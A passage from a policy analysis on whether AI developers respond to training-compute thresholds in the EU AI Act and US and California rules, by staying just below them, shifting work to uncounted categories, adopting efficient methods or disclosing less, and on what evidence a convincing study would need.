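| Keep a training run just below the threshold | Unusually many models slightly under it | Similar budgets or clusters |
| Move work into uncounted categories | Reported compute falls, but total GPU-hours do not | The new methods make models cheaper to run |
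| Choose methods that need less compute | Equally capable models use less training compute | Technical progress and cost-cutting |
| Publish less | Fewer public compute figures | Commercial secrecy |

The incentive to stay below a threshold is strongest for a developer whose planned training run is only slightly above it. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act requires a provider to evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could hope to avoid these duties by using about a sixth less compute. One planning a run of 10^27 FLOP would have to give up 99% of its compute, which no frontier company is likely to do to save on compliance. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk class, so staying under it doesn't guarantee that a developer will avoid these duties.

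Economists test for this kind of behaviour in tax data. If a tax rises at a certain income and unusually many people report an income just below it, they are probably responding to the tax. Nobody seems to have published such a test for training compute at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

The test would be difficult because there are few models. Kumar and Manning's figures imply that about 28 public models were between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in April 2025. If models were equally dense on a logarithmic scale just below that range, about three would fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Chance alone would produce five or more about one time in seven, so only seven or more would look suspicious. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 implies about eight models between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and it would then take about 14 to look suspicious.

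Errors in the estimates would make the evidence even less clear. The two standard methods of estimating compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is enough to move a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP across the threshold. Estimates based on a model's benchmark scores are useless for this test, because a model deliberately trained with less compute to reach the same ability would still receive the estimate typical for its scores.

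Another approach would be to compare the number of models above the threshold with a forecast made before the rule applied. Kumar and Manning's forecast uses data from before the AI Act became law, but its range is too wide for this comparison. If the Act led a fifth of developers to stay below 10^25 FLOP, the median for 2028 would drop from 165 models to 132, which is still well inside the 90% interval.

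Even clear clustering of reported figures below the threshold wouldn't prove that developers had trained smaller models. The Commission allows a 30% margin, so a developer with two honest estimates, one on either side of the threshold, might report the lower one without changing the training run.

### Uncounted work

Casper and colleagues use the term "creative compliance" for lowering a compute total through loose counting rules. The earlier example of one project counted under four sets of rules showed how much the choice of rules can change the total. But they argue from incentives and don't report any developer that reorganised its work because of a threshold. Their main example, DeepSeek's low cost figure for V3, was probably meant more to impress the public than to avoid a legal limit.

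Emissions reporting has the same weakness. Downar and colleagues measured only the emissions from companies' own plants. A company could reduce these by shutting down its generator and buying electricity, which would move the emissions to the power company. It might also have moved production outside Europe, where the researchers had no data. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites an estimate that emissions elsewhere in a company's supply chain, which the study also left out, average 11.4 times those from its own operations and the energy it buys.

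Differences between laws could help show whether developers respond to counting rules. According to Epoch AI, the 2023 US executive order did not count the compute used to generate synthetic data, whereas the EU does. A developer subject only to the US order would have had a reason to rely more on synthetic data. But the order lasted only about 15 months, and developers had strong technical reasons to use more synthetic data anyway.

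The same is true of distillation. Meta trained the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models partly by having them imitate a larger one called Behemoth. According to Epoch, developers do this because smaller models are faster and need less hardware to run. A developer with millions of users would save money this way even if there were no compute thresholds.

### Pressure towards methods that use less compute

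CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, argues that the AI Act's thresholds depart from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technical method over another. If two methods produce equally capable and risky models, but one needs 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 2 × 10^25, only the model made with the second method automatically falls into the systemic-risk class. Over time, that could steer developers near the threshold towards the first method.

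*Beyond Training* finds that all existing legal compute thresholds impose duties based on training compute and none based on inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much computation to answer each question. Avoiding a threshold this way would be expensive, because the developer or its customers would pay for the extra computation in every answer. It makes sense for a few very valuable questions but not for an ordinary chatbot. The paper suggests adding a lower threshold, for instance 10^24 FLOP, for models whose later training prepares them to benefit from long reasoning.

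Any developer with a limited budget already has good reason to look for efficient methods, whatever the law requires. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. It credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data.

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how easily a study could mistake this kind of progress for an effect of regulation. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch's explanation is that reasoning training had become a better use of extra compute than more pre-training. By Epoch's figures, DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a US mathematics competition for school students during reasoning training that took only a fifth as much compute as pre-training the underlying model. OpenAI could therefore improve its product without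 a larger pre-training run, and a smaller model would also cost less to serve. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the month in which the AI Act's duties for these models began to apply, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the law with the drop in compute. Using less compute would have spared OpenAI the Act's extra duties for GPT-5 only if it took the model below 10^25 FLOP.

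### Publishing less

Companies have become less open about compute since governments introduced thresholds based on it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Stanford HAI's 2026 report notes that US developers have not directly reported the training compute of their models in recent years. Neither publication gives a count of how many developers still disclose it.

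Part of the fall in the index comes from changes to the index itself. The 2025 edition added new questions and assessed companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the index covered thirteen companies and that xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14. If four of the thirteen had been newcomers with 14 points each and the other nine had kept an average of 58, the overall average would still have been about 44. Newcomers alone therefore probably don't account for the whole fall, and the rest must come from the new questions or from companies disclosing less.

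It is doubtful that compute thresholds made developers secretive, because the secrecy started earlier. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months before the US executive order, without publishing the inputs needed to calculate its training compute. Meta published a compute figure for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, the year the EU AI Act became law, even though the figure was almost four times the EU threshold. Competition explains both the early secrecy and its spread at least as well as regulation does. Stanford HAI thinks transparency depends mainly on what each company chooses to do.

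A provider can't avoid the duty in Europe by withholding a compute figure from the public, because it still has to give the figure to the Commission. Developers have a stronger incentive to withhold it in California, where they don't submit a compute figure and a published total above 10^26 operations would show that the law covers them. But a company that publishes safety documents under that law has already revealed that it considers itself covered.

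### What would a convincing study need?

To tell whether the 10^25 FLOP threshold changes what developers do, a researcher would need the compute of individual training runs on both sides of it, from before and after the rule. Notifications to the Commission can't provide this, because they cover only models above the threshold. The AI Office could request the documentation that providers of smaller general-purpose models have to keep, although some open-source models are exempt. It would need figures calculated by the same method for every model, preferably including planned as well as final totals. If several developers had planned to use slightly more than 10^25 FLOP and then used slightly less, that would be much better evidence that the threshold affected them than a cluster of final totals just below it.

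The best chance to test whether the law affects how much compute developers use would come if the Commission changed the threshold. If models clustered just below 10^25 FLOP because developers had similar budgets or hardware, there would be no reason for the cluster to move to the new threshold. If it did move, the law would be the most plausible cause. Researchers could also look for clustering at amounts with no legal meaning, such as 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and compare models intended for the EU with models that developers never planned to offer there.

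A researcher would need itemised GPU-hours for the whole project to find out whether a developer had moved work into uncounted categories. If the counted total fell and the uncounted items grew by about as much, that would suggest the developer had relabelled work or replaced counted work with uncounted work. If the total for the whole project fell and the model was no less capable, that would suggest better methods, though a threshold might still have influenced which methods the developer pursued.

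Testing the effect of publicity would be harder, because there are too few frontier developers for a randomised trial like Allcott's. A regulator that already held several years of confidential figures could start publishing them for some companies a year before others. This would change only the audience and keep the measurement the same, much as the UK emissions rule did. Anthropic's published share for safety research can't yet be used to test this, because there are no earlier figures to compare it with. If the share rises in later disclosures, the cause could be new research priorities rather than public pressure.

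With so few companies, planning documents and interviews with staff may be more informative than statistics. A memo recommending a smaller run to stay below 10^25 FLOP would be direct evidence of a response at one company, even if no pattern appeared across the industry. A researcher would have to ask for the documents behind all the large runs in a given period, including those far from the threshold, because a company that chose which documents to share could leave out such a memo.
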